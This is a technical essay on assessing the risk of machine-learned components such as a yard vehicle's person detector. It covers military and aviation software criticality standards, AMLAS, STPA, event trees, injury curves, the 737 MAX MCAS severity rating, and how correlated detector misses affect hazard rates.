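Stricter rules should leave fewer faults in the software. Delseny and colleagues explain that this is meant to make the likelihood of the remaining faults an acceptable risk, but RTCA doesn't put a number on that likelihood. Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't give a program a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an engineer can't enter such a figure in the safety calculation.

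DO-178C has no equivalent of the military control categories. The aircraft's designers consider the system's architecture when they assign a program's level, so an independent backup may reduce the level required. Category 3 of the military scheme makes a similar allowance.

IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, when they decide on its safety class. The class depends on the harm that could follow: A for no injury, B for an injury that isn't serious, and C for a serious injury or death. Only protective measures outside the software can lower the class.

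This rule is for deciding how carefully to develop the software, and it doesn't predict how often the software will fail. Using it in a risk estimate would greatly change the result. Suppose workers step into the yard vehicle's path 200 times a year and the detector misses one in 1,000, which gives the earlier figures of 0.2 hazardous situations and 0.0002 collisions a year. If the detector failed every time, both figures would rise 1,000-fold, to 200 hazardous situations and 0.2 collisions.

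The assumption is useful because it makes a manufacturer find out whether the other barriers are good enough by themselves. Its drawback is that using a much better detector does not change the classification. This may not matter much for ordinary software, since nobody can say with confidence how much better one program is than another, but a developer can often measure the difference between two person detectors in an afternoon.

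### What code analysis misses in a trained network

The military tasks are based on the assumption that an engineer can learn how software behaves by examining its code. For example, a conventional braking rule might be to brake if the stop button is pressed, or if a person is in the path and less than 20 metres away. Under the strictest coverage requirement, modified condition/decision coverage, a tester must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. A tester working from the written rule would soon notice if the programmer had left out the distance condition.

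A trained detector's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, often millions of numbers adjusted during training. The code that applies the weights consists largely of multiplications and additions, with few decisions to test. A test using a handful of pictures could run every line of that code without including a crouching man in a dark raincoat. The developer would have complete code coverage but know very little about which people the detector misses.

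Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, trace the difficulty to the specification. Engineers verify conventional software by comparing its behaviour with a written specification. For a learned component, the choice of training data and training objective largely replaces the written specification, so it is unclear what engineers should compare the behaviour with.

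The engineers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Loren Edwards examine the consequences for MIL-STD-882E in a Navy-funded study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). They conclude that a programme probably could not complete the SwCI 1 tasks for a learned function. Testing every possible input instead would take too long even for small systems.

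The test case for the analysis is an invented programme in which two identical robots each carry a package to the same person. The robots ride in trucks part of the way and walk the rest using satellite navigation. At a certain distance, a switch hands control to a neural network that recognises the recipient from the side and steers towards them. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. Some passers-by look much like the recipient, and most of the training pictures are synthetic, as are the backgrounds.

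The robots also have to arrive at the same time, so a second learned component adjusts their speed and direction. The recipient will not wait for a late package, and the second robot might then hand it to somebody else. Walking too slowly, which would be harmless on most errands, is therefore a hazardous action here, even if the network that recognises faces and profiles has made no mistake.

The engineers found that the early steps of the military method worked as usual, since severity, control category and index don't depend on whether a function is learned. The difficulty begins only with the tasks that the index requires. The team was still building the software when it published the study, so there are no counts of wrong deliveries. The case is a useful trial of the paperwork, but it provides no evidence about how often such robots would fail.

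The study's main advice is to give learned software less authority. A developer should first ask whether conventional code could do the job. If not, the developer should document whether a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check the learned function. For software that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information, category 3 is the lowest authority available. Moving a function with a Catastrophic hazard to category 3 changes its index from 1 to 2 and removes the requirement for code analysis.

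This is sensible if the added check catches the network's errors. In the yard, two conventional scanners that could override the detector would make its misses much less dangerous. But Nagy and Sivapragasam's advice removes only one of the architecture, design and code analyses, and an index of 2 still requires the others, including the design analysis. They list as an open question what any of these analyses means when the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works.

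Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, use the same robots to examine how a human operator could provide the check. The operator can follow the robots on a screen, verify the recipient by eye, cancel a delivery or take manual control. They argue that this involvement lowers the function's criticality, so the function no longer needs a code check.

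That seems too generous for an operator who can only interrupt. Category 3 requires somebody or something to complete the command, as well as redundant protection. A robot that delivers its package unless the operator objects looks more like category 2, where the index for a Catastrophic hazard is still 1. Kroll and Berzins add that human supervisors are often ineffective because they depend on the automation, grow tired of alarms or lose their own skills. They consider these problems manageable, but a programme that ignores them could get a less strict index without making anybody safer.

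### Changing the tasks

If code analysis reveals little about a learned component, a programme could keep the idea of a level of rigor and replace the tasks. The best-known attempt is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* at the University of York. The developer builds a safety case for the learned component while developing it, in six stages. For the yard vehicle they might look like this:

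1. Scoping: describe the detector's role in the vehicle and the safety requirements that fall to it.
2. Requirements: turn these into testable requirements for the detector, such as finding a crouching adult at 20 metres in rain.
3. Data: show that the pictures for training and testing cover those conditions.
4. Learning: justify the type of model and the way the developer trained it.
5. Verification: test the trained detector against its requirements, on pictures that played no part in training.
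6. Deployment: check that it still meets them on the vehicle's own computer, together with the camera and brakes.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to emergency braking for pedestrians, a case much like the yard vehicle, and reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

The best argument for this approach is that it requires people to look for the causes of errors. In the third stage, somebody has to ask what the yard's workers wear, and the developer can then add pictures of people in dark raincoats before the vehicle moves. The approach also doesn't depend on operating history, which a new vehicle lacks.

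Still, nobody can turn 34 pieces of evidence or 71 software objectives into a probability, and the new tasks have a much shorter track record. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network based in Britain, published a broader list in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. One objective is that a system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with those used in its training. Several projects had used an earlier version, but the working group still did not consider the objectives "proven through use" and found their theoretical justification much stronger than their practical one.

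In 2025, LaRue and Ruiz proposed borrowing measures from ISO 26262. These would give military developers more detailed tasks, but they would not remove the difficulty either, because the standard was not designed around a detector's everyday errors. Given the 2026 warning about components with the standard's lowest rating, a developer who used the rating to decide how much work to do could put too little into the detector.

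AMLAS, too, combines procedure with measurement. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, so a developer who follows the method will measure how often the detector misses people. It is still disputed whether the engineer may use that measurement as a probability in the risk calculation, or only as evidence that the detector meets a requirement.

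### Using the measured error rate

Delseny and colleagues, a group drawn largely from French aerospace, rail and car companies, favour using a failure probability. They argue that if software standards also covered the random errors of learned models, a learned component's specification would include an acceptable error rate, much as a hardware component's does.

They call learned models "fundamentally stochastic", but a trained detector's misses, like the failures of the stop button, look random mainly because nobody knows what the software will encounter next. The practical difference is that detectors fail much more often than well-tested conventional programs. A developer can run 100,000 labelled pictures through a detector and count the misses, so the military objection about missing historical data is much weaker for detectors.

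The group also offers a useful way to decide how much process evidence matters. It depends on how the model's error rate compares with the rate that the system can accept. Suppose the yard could accept one missed worker in 100,000 encounters:

- If the detector misses one in 1,000, even perfect code would leave the misses 100 times too frequent. Stricter development rules are beside the point, and the vehicle needs an independent safeguard such as the scanner.
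- If the detector misses about one in 100,000, the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults both matter, and together they have to stay within the limit.
- If the detector misses one in 10 million, ordinary faults probably dominate, and the existing software standards are the right tool.

Many learned components are probably in the first group. For them, even a roughly correct measured rate is useful, because the engineer can use it to work out how reliable the scanner has to be.

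The weak point is the step from a set of pictures to the yard. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that they have no workable solution for it, and they illustrate the problem with a theorem from statistical learning theory. The theorem limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples, provided that both come from the same distribution of situations. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the limit is:

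gap ≤ √(VC ÷ N)

N is the number of training examples, and VC measures how complex a set of patterns the type of model can fit. For a network with a VC of 100,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most one in 100,000 takes N = 10⁵ ÷ (10⁻⁵)² = 10¹⁵ examples. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would need about a million years to collect them.

The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, and a developer can learn much more from far fewer pictures by testing the model on examples it has never seen. But such a test doesn't help if the pictures come from a summer day shift and the vehicle works on winter nights. An easy yard could produce fewer errors than a hard test, so Kroll and Berzins overstate the problem when they say that performance is necessarily lower in real use than in the laboratory. Still, a safety engineer would be unwise to count on the yard being easier than the test.

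An error rate also needs a unit of exposure, such as per obstacle or per hour. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a detector makes one error per 1,000 obstacles. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. A specification that gave only the error rate per obstacle would not show this 60-fold difference.

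It is easy to confuse a classifier's error rate with the likelihood of harm. Nagy and Miller take a classifier that is right 90% of the time and treat the remaining 10% as the likelihood that a weapon would mistake a hospital or church for a missile launcher. But the errors also include launchers the classifier missed, and the likelihood of hitting a hospital depends on how often hospitals come into view and what else could stop the weapon.

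A yard engineer would do best to ask for both an error rate and the AMLAS documents. The engineer can't tell from an error rate alone whether the test included people crouching, carrying boxes or working in the rain, and can't work out from the documents alone whether a scanner that fails once in 500 times is good enough.

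## How is the severity of an action's consequences established?

The risk matrix and the software criticality index both start from a severity category, so a wrong category can distort both the risk level and the amount of analysis and testing. An engineer assessing a relay can usually ask what happens when the part breaks, but for a software action the engineer also has to ask what the vehicle is doing at that moment and who is nearby.

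### Functional hazard analysis

In a *functional hazard analysis*, the analyst lists every function of the system, works out what would happen if each one acted wrongly, late or not at all, and assigns each result a severity category. The *JSSSEH Implementation Guide* (2018), which covers software safety work under MIL-STD-882E, advises analysts to write down what they think the system can do and compare that list with the specification. The comparison can reveal undocumented functions, especially in systems built from off-the-shelf parts.

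Part of the analysis for the yard vehicle might look like this:

| Function | What goes wrong | Possible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person in the path | Doesn't brake | Hits a worker at full speed | Catastrophic |
| | Brakes late | Hits a worker at lower speed | Catastrophic |
| | Brakes with the path clear | Load falls off | Marginal |
| Hold the brakes while a worker connects a trailer | Releases them | Crushes the worker | Catastrophic |
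| Report the vehicle's position to the yard office | Sends nothing | A trailer waits | Negligible |
| | Sends the wrong lane | The office directs a worker into the vehicle's path | Catastrophic |

The last row shows why the analyst has to go through the routine functions too. People act on a position report, even though it doesn't move any machinery.

Civil aviation has an analysis of the same name, which engineers use mainly to discover hazards. Developers use the military version mainly to identify the software's safety-related functions and the parts of the design that perform them, so they know where the level of rigor applies, but one table can serve both purposes.

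The UK Ministry of Defence warns in *Functional Safety Analysis* that the method may miss hazards if the list of functions is incomplete, and that it is poor at finding hazards that come from a component itself or from its location. For example, a battery fire under the yard vehicle's electronics isn't a badly performed function, so the team needs another technique to find that hazard.

The prompts usually used to identify possible failures may be too narrow for learned components. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adds prompts such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" to an older method for examining deviations from intended behaviour. In a trial on a small self-driving factory vehicle, "misinterpretation" is used to identify the possibility that the vehicle treats a shiny floor as open space, and a prompt about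 bias is used to identify poor detection of dark-coloured objects. Britain's workplace safety regulator funded the work, but the paper isn't the regulator's policy.

The same worksheets show how multiplying scores can obscure severity. Chambers scores severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, apparently out of ten, and multiplies them. An attack on the sensors that hides a real obstacle scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. A planning failure that causes erratic movements and longer journeys is less severe but ranks higher, at 7 × 4 × 6 = 168. The scores are illustrative, but the arithmetic has the same weakness as risk matrices that multiply class numbers.

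### STPA and hazards without a failure

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from the commands that control a system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set it out in four steps:

1. Define the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. In the yard, the loss might be a worker's life and the hazard a vehicle too close to a person to stop.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. The supervisor can stop the control program, and the program commands the brakes and receives the detector's output.
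3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why the vehicle might not carry out a safe one.

Step 3 considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Way | Example for the brake command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The program doesn't brake while a worker is in the path |
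| Somebody gives it | The program brakes hard while a lorry is close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The program brakes when the worker is already closer than the stopping distance |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The program releases the brakes while the worker is still in front |

Each entry has to name the situation in which a command is unsafe because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. They also want the entry to describe the real situation, such as "while a worker is in the path", and to leave errors in the controller's model of that situation to step 4, where the analyst looks for causes.

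Suppose a worker stops in front of the yard vehicle, and the vehicle brakes as it should. The worker then crawls under the trailer to check a hose, out of the camera's view. The detector correctly finds no person in the picture, so the program waits two seconds, as its specification requires, and releases the brakes while the worker is still under the trailer. Every part has met its requirements, but the specification is flawed because it treats anyone the camera can't see as having left the area.

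A functional analysis might also list "releases the brakes too soon". But an analyst who thinks of that entry as a malfunction would look for a broken brake valve or a programming error and find neither. STPA prompts the analyst to ask what information the program needs before it can safely release the brakes. It might need a signal from a button that the worker presses after coming out.

Leveson and Thomas collect real cases of this kind. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers expected but nobody had included in the software requirements. The software shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile, as planned. An antenna blocked the dummy's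 line of fire, so the software, which could substitute a better-placed missile, launched a live one.

The handbook claims that, in comparisons, STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. That claim deserves some caution because it comes from people who teach the method. The case for using STPA alongside other analyses is stronger because it doesn't depend on STPA outperforming them. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* presents STPA as a supplement for US Army aviation and only part of the solution.

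The results also depend on who does the analysis, especially in step 4, which relies heavily on imagination. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports that a more formal method of building scenarios is more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws. The formal method also has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives a severity but no probability. It traces each unsafe command to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so a team can rank the commands by the worst loss they could cause. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't behave randomly enough for failure probabilities to make sense, but the stop button that failed on 1% of presses is a counterexample.

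### The same command in two situations

The severity of a brake command depends on the situation in which it is carried out. Suppose a yard vehicle travelling at 30 km/h brakes at 6 metres per second squared because its detector falsely detects a person. It stops in about 6 metres, and if the lane is empty and the load is well secured, nothing else happens.

A lorry might be following 10 metres behind, at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the lorry covers 12.5 metres, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The lorry needs about 21 metres to stop but has only 16, so it hits the yard vehicle at roughly 24 km/h. With a gap of 20 metres, it would have stopped in time. The detector makes the same error and the program gives the same command in all three cases.

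A 2012 landing accident in Moscow, which Leveson and Thomas also describe, shows how much the situation can change an action's effect. The crew of a Tupolev airliner applied high engine power to slow down, expecting the thrust reversers to direct the thrust forwards. The aircraft had touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels hadn't activated, so the reversers stayed shut. The engine power accelerated the aircraft, which eventually hit a highway embankment.

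McDermid and colleagues think the hazards of many autonomous systems can realistically be identified only scenario by scenario, which raises the question of whether the team has considered enough scenarios. The FAA also expects an assessment to consider the stage of flight, the crew's expected actions and the weather. Its severity classes include harm to the crew's ability to cope. A failure can be Hazardous before anyone is hurt if it leaves the pilots so overloaded that nobody can rely on them to do their jobs.

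### From a hazard to an injury

An *event tree* starts from one event and branches at each point where events could go differently. The engineer gives every branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. For the yard vehicle, the tree can start with the vehicle driving toward a worker it hasn't detected, which happens 0.2 times a year. By the earlier figures, the scanner fails once in 500 times and the worker jumps clear half the time. Suppose also that one collision in ten kills the worker, three in ten cause permanent partial disability, and the other six keep the worker off work for some days.

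| Path | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner stops the vehicle | 0.2 × 0.998 | 0.1996 |
| Scanner fails, worker jumps clear | 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Collision, lost work days | 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.00012 |
| Collision, permanent partial disability | 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.00006 |
| Collision, death | 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.00002 |

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier events in its branch. If the scanner tends to fail in heavy rain, when the ground is also slippery, the worker may jump clear much less than half the time after a scanner failure. Using the average for all weather would then underestimate the likelihood of a collision.

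The final split between injuries can come from an *injury risk curve*, which researchers fit to records of real collisions or to laboratory tests. It gives the probability of an injury at or above some level for each impact speed, often in this form:

P(v) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(a − bv))

Here v is the impact speed, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, fitted such a curve to adults struck by the fronts of cars in Germany. With v in km/h, they found a = 6.9 and b = 0.090, which gives these risks:

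| Impact speed | Probability of death |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5% |
| 40 km/h | 3.6% |
| 50 km/h | 8.3% |
| 70 km/h | 35% |

A car that brakes late may do much less harm than one that doesn't brake at all. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes less than 8 metres of hard braking and cuts the risk of death by more than four-fifths. An engineer who recorded both cases as "collision" would miss this difference.

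To get the probability of each injury level, the engineer subtracts one curve from another. If the chance of death at some speed is 8%, and a second curve gives a 40% chance of at least a serious injury at that speed, the chance of a serious injury that the person survives is 32%.

Curves depend heavily on which collisions are in the data. Rosén and Sander found much lower risks than earlier studies had, mainly because the earlier samples contained too many severe accidents. The German curve would also be a poor estimate of the risk in the yard, because a vehicle hauling a trailer can kill at walking pace if its wheels run over someone, while most people hit by a car at that speed survive.

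### Worst credible outcome or the whole spread

The event tree gives three injury levels for one collision, but each entry in a risk matrix has only one severity. Many teams enter the *worst credible outcome*, meaning the worst result that could reasonably happen, excluding very unlikely combinations of events. The alternative is to enter each outcome on its own line with its own probability.

The probability must be for the same outcome as the severity. If a needless stop that spills a load has a probability of 1 in 20 per year, and one such stop in 1,000 also kills the driver behind, then the probability to pair with the death is 1 in 20,000 per year.

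| Severity entered | Probability entered | Code and label |
|---|---|---|
| Spilt load | Spilt load, 1 in 20 | 3B, Serious |
| Death | Death, 1 in 20,000 | 1D, Serious |
| Death | Spilt load, 1 in 20 | 1B, High |
| Spilt load | Death, 1 in 20,000 | 3D, Medium |

The top two rows are correct. The third overstates the risk because it treats every spilt load as a death. The fourth gives spilt loads the probability of a death, which understates the risk. The earlier rating of the collision hazard had the same kind of error as the third row, because it combined the severity of a death with the probability of any collision, which is 1 in 5,000. The probability of a death in the event tree is 1 in 50,000. The code is 1D in both cases only because the Remote level is wide enough to include both probabilities.

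Using the worst credible outcome takes less data and prevents a mild average from obscuring a possible death. But it can make a useful safety measure look worthless. Suppose the yard lowers its speed limit, so that one collision in 50 kills someone instead of one in ten. The worst credible outcome is still death, and the number of collisions may hardly change. A team that entered the probability of a collision would record no improvement, while one that entered the probability of death would record a fivefold reduction. According to the *JSSSEH Implementation Guide*, protective measures generally lower a mishap's probability but don't change its severity category, so a team that enters the wrong probability will miss their effect.

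STPA deliberately assumes the worst case. Leveson and Thomas list a command as unsafe even if a backup would normally prevent the harm, because the backup might not work and engineers would want to prevent the command anyway. This suits a team deciding what to design against, but it gives the official who accepts the risk no estimate of how often anybody would be hurt.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of safety

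A detector's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, so a missed worker and a false alarm count equally. Suppose a developer tests two detectors on the same 10,000 situations, 100 of which have a person in the path.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Person present, detector reports one | 80 | 98 |
| Person present, detector misses them | 20 | 2 |
| Path clear, detector reports nobody | 9,870 | 9,702 |
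| Path clear, detector reports a person | 30 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Detector A makes a quarter as many errors as B but misses ten times as many people. A detector that never reported anybody would be 99% accurate on this test, which is also more accurate than B.

To compare the detectors on safety, an engineer can multiply how often each kind of error occurs by its average consequence. By the earlier figures, a missed worker leads to a collision once in 1,000 times. If a collision counts as a $10 million loss, each miss costs $10,000 on average. If one needless stop in 1,000 spills a $200,000 load, each false alarm costs $200 on average.

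- Detector A: 20 × $10,000 + 30 × $200 = $206,000
- Detector B: 2 × $10,000 + 198 × $200 = $59,600

B has 18 fewer misses than A and 168 more false alarms, so it is the better detector as long as a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm (168 ÷ 18). Here a miss does 50 times as much, so the choice doesn't depend much on the exact harm assigned to each error. In a yard where lorries follow closely and hardly anyone walks, the ratio could fall below nine, and A would be the safer choice. The mix of situations matters too, because a yard with fewer people than the test would have fewer misses and proportionally more false alarms.

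Misses differ in severity, since failing to detect an object 5 metres away is far more dangerous than failing to detect one 60 metres away. McDermid and colleagues recommend that engineers trace the effects of missed and misidentified objects much as they trace the effects of failed parts. A developer following this advice would report misses by distance and speed so that the engineer can weight each group separately.

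### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show how much can depend on one severity judgement. The plane had larger engines than earlier models, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots, though it contained no machine learning. It relied on a single sensor's reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

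The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing classed such an activation in normal flight as Major, meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The rating applied even if MCAS moved the tail surface as far as it could.

That rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure. If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail surface.

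Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots could see a wheel turning in the cockpit, feel the control column grow heavier and notice the nose dropping. But the test didn't include the sensor fault that could cause the tail surface to move this way. In the real aircraft, the sensor's false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

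Three crews met the full combination:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain switched off the motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew landed safely.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but didn't fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the motor, but the nose was still hard to hold up. Flight data suggest that the motor was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

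These flights are too few to give a rate, and two of them drew attention because they crashed, but they show that prompt recovery was not a safe assumption. Boeing's severity rating of Major was fair only if pilots nearly always responded as expected, so it relied on an unstated assumption about probability. The worst credible outcome was the loss of the aircraft.

Under the FAA's current limits, a Catastrophic failure condition must be about 10,000 times rarer than a Major one. The FAA also does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a design that could act on one bad sensor would have been very hard to justify with a Catastrophic rating.

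In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. After pilots evaluated it again in a simulator, Boeing kept the same hazard class. An international panel of aviation authorities, the JATR (2019), asked whether poor communication was part of the reason the consequences were not addressed as MCAS changed from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The panel also favoured removing hazards through design over relying on pilots to deal with them.

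The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a failure hadn't adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers who had assumed an immediate and correct response to consider every alert that could accompany the failure. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider the errors that crews can reasonably be expected to make after a failure.

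## How is the probability of a hazardous action estimated?

Severity describes what a missed worker could cost. To find out how often the yard vehicle will drive on towards one, an engineer needs to know which situations the vehicle meets, how often it meets them and how often it acts wrongly in each. The basic formula multiplies the last two and adds up the results:

Rate of hazardous action = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + f₃e₃ + …

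Here f is how often a situation occurs, and e is the probability that the learned component causes the wrong action in it. The earlier rate of 0.2 a year came from 200 encounters with workers and an average miss rate of one in 1,000. Splitting the encounters by situation might give this:

| Situation | Encounters per year | Probability of driving on | Hazardous actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
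| Worker walking, daylight | 150 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| Worker walking, dark or rain | 45 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| Worker crouching in dark clothes | 5 | 0.028 | 0.14 |
| Total | 200 | 0.001 on average | 0.2 |

Crouching workers make up 2.5% of the encounters but 70% of the hazardous actions. The developer should address these encounters first, or the yard should find a way to keep crouching workers out of the lane. Needless stops require a separate sum over situations in which the path is clear. They are probably best counted per hour of driving, since there is no encounter to count.

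### The operational profile

The *operational profile* describes the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. It contains more information than the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to operate. The domain might include rain and darkness without specifying how much of either to expect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction for automated vehicles, whose assessors need the probabilities of scenarios within the domain as well as a list of possible scenarios.

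A test-set error rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, so the same detector can have different error rates on different tests. If the developer tests the detector on equal numbers of pictures from the three rows, it will miss about one worker in 100, ten times the rate in the yard. If the test leaves out crouching workers but otherwise matches the yard, the detector will miss about one in 3,250, less than a third of the yard's rate.

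The mix of questions can have a large effect on accuracy in real systems too. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) used two reading-comprehension test sets on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 10% the second, GPT-4o would answer about 87% correctly. With the opposite mix, it would answer about 59% correctly. The mixes used in the paper were illustrative, since nobody had measured what users actually ask.

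A test set that matches the yard is hard to collect. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a random sample of images is generally infeasible. Developers also have good reason to collect images in proportions that differ from the yard's, because a detector trained on the yard's proportions would have very few examples of crouching workers to learn from.

The formula avoids this problem because f and e can come from different data. The engineer can use ordinary yard footage to estimate how often each situation occurs, without marking every person in it. The developer can estimate the error probabilities from a labelled set with plenty of rare cases, provided that the results are broken down by situation, because an average over the whole set can't be converted afterwards to match how often each situation occurs in the yard.

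Counting the errors also takes some care. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a vehicle continue or intervenes. They count each use of the monitor as one demand and include only demands from a narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban daytime driving at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version.

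If the monitor lets the vehicle carry on, later recordings usually show whether that was right. If it intervenes, for example by braking, a safe outcome doesn't prove that the intervention was necessary. An engineer then has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually with a simulation that has its own errors.

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned about logs that record errors without distinguishing misses from false alarms. They find that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the yard vehicle, the log should record the type of every error, along with the light, the weather and the software version.

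### From missed frames to missed people

The e in the formula refers to a wrong action, but developers usually measure errors on single frames, so the engineer has to work out how often misses occur in a row. Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second and misses 1% of the frames that contain a person. Ten misses in a row would delay braking by one second. At 30 km/h, the yard vehicle covers about 8 metres in that time, which is more than its stopping distance.

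If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses ten particular frames in a row is:

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

This would practically never happen. Now suppose that after one miss, the detector has a 90% chance of missing the next frame too:

0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.004

That is about one in 260. The overall error rate is still 1% per frame if the detector starts a new run of misses about once in 1,000 frames. In an encounter lasting three seconds, a run of ten misses could start at several points, so the probability of at least one such run is about 1.2%. A per-frame error rate of 1% can therefore mean either a negligible risk or a serious one.

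Which calculation is more accurate often depends on the cause of the errors. According to *The missing link*, errors caused by raindrops or snow in front of a sensor can be treated as independent while the bad weather lasts, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car will repeat, because the surface is the same in every frame. Errors caused by a worker's dark raincoat will repeat for the same reason.

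Studies of real detectors report both brief and persistent misses. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when hardly anything has moved, which suggests that some misses are brief. But *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated.

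Motro and Ghosh give an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. A tracker, which is a program that links detections over time, had followed a car for a while and calculated a 99.9% probability that the car existed. The laser-scanner detector then missed the car three times in a row, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light. If misses were independent and each had a 5% chance, the probability that the car existed would fall to 11%. When they allowed for misses that persist, it fell only to 87.5%, and the detector did find the car again. Allowing for persistent misses improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

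Some errors last much longer. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 frames. In another recording, a tracker reported a vehicle that didn't exist for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have reduced the car's speed by a total of about 26 km/h.

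Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how common such errors are. They also found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they had set for a critical error. Even the 16-second miss required only moderate braking, partly because both vehicles were slowing to a stop.

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, which raises the number of misses needed to cause harm. In the system that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines, the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and another five lead to a crash with a stopped car. With the 90% chance used above, the probability that the detector misses all 14 frames in a given sequence is about 1 in 390. Treating the misses as independent would give 10⁻²⁸, so the tracker helps much less than that calculation suggests.

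Simulations also suggest that the length of the gaps in detection matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light while its perception switched at random between detecting the vehicle and missing it. Once the car detected the vehicle more than about 75% of the time, the length of the gaps mattered far more than the exact percentage. In a different simulation, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of highway runs.

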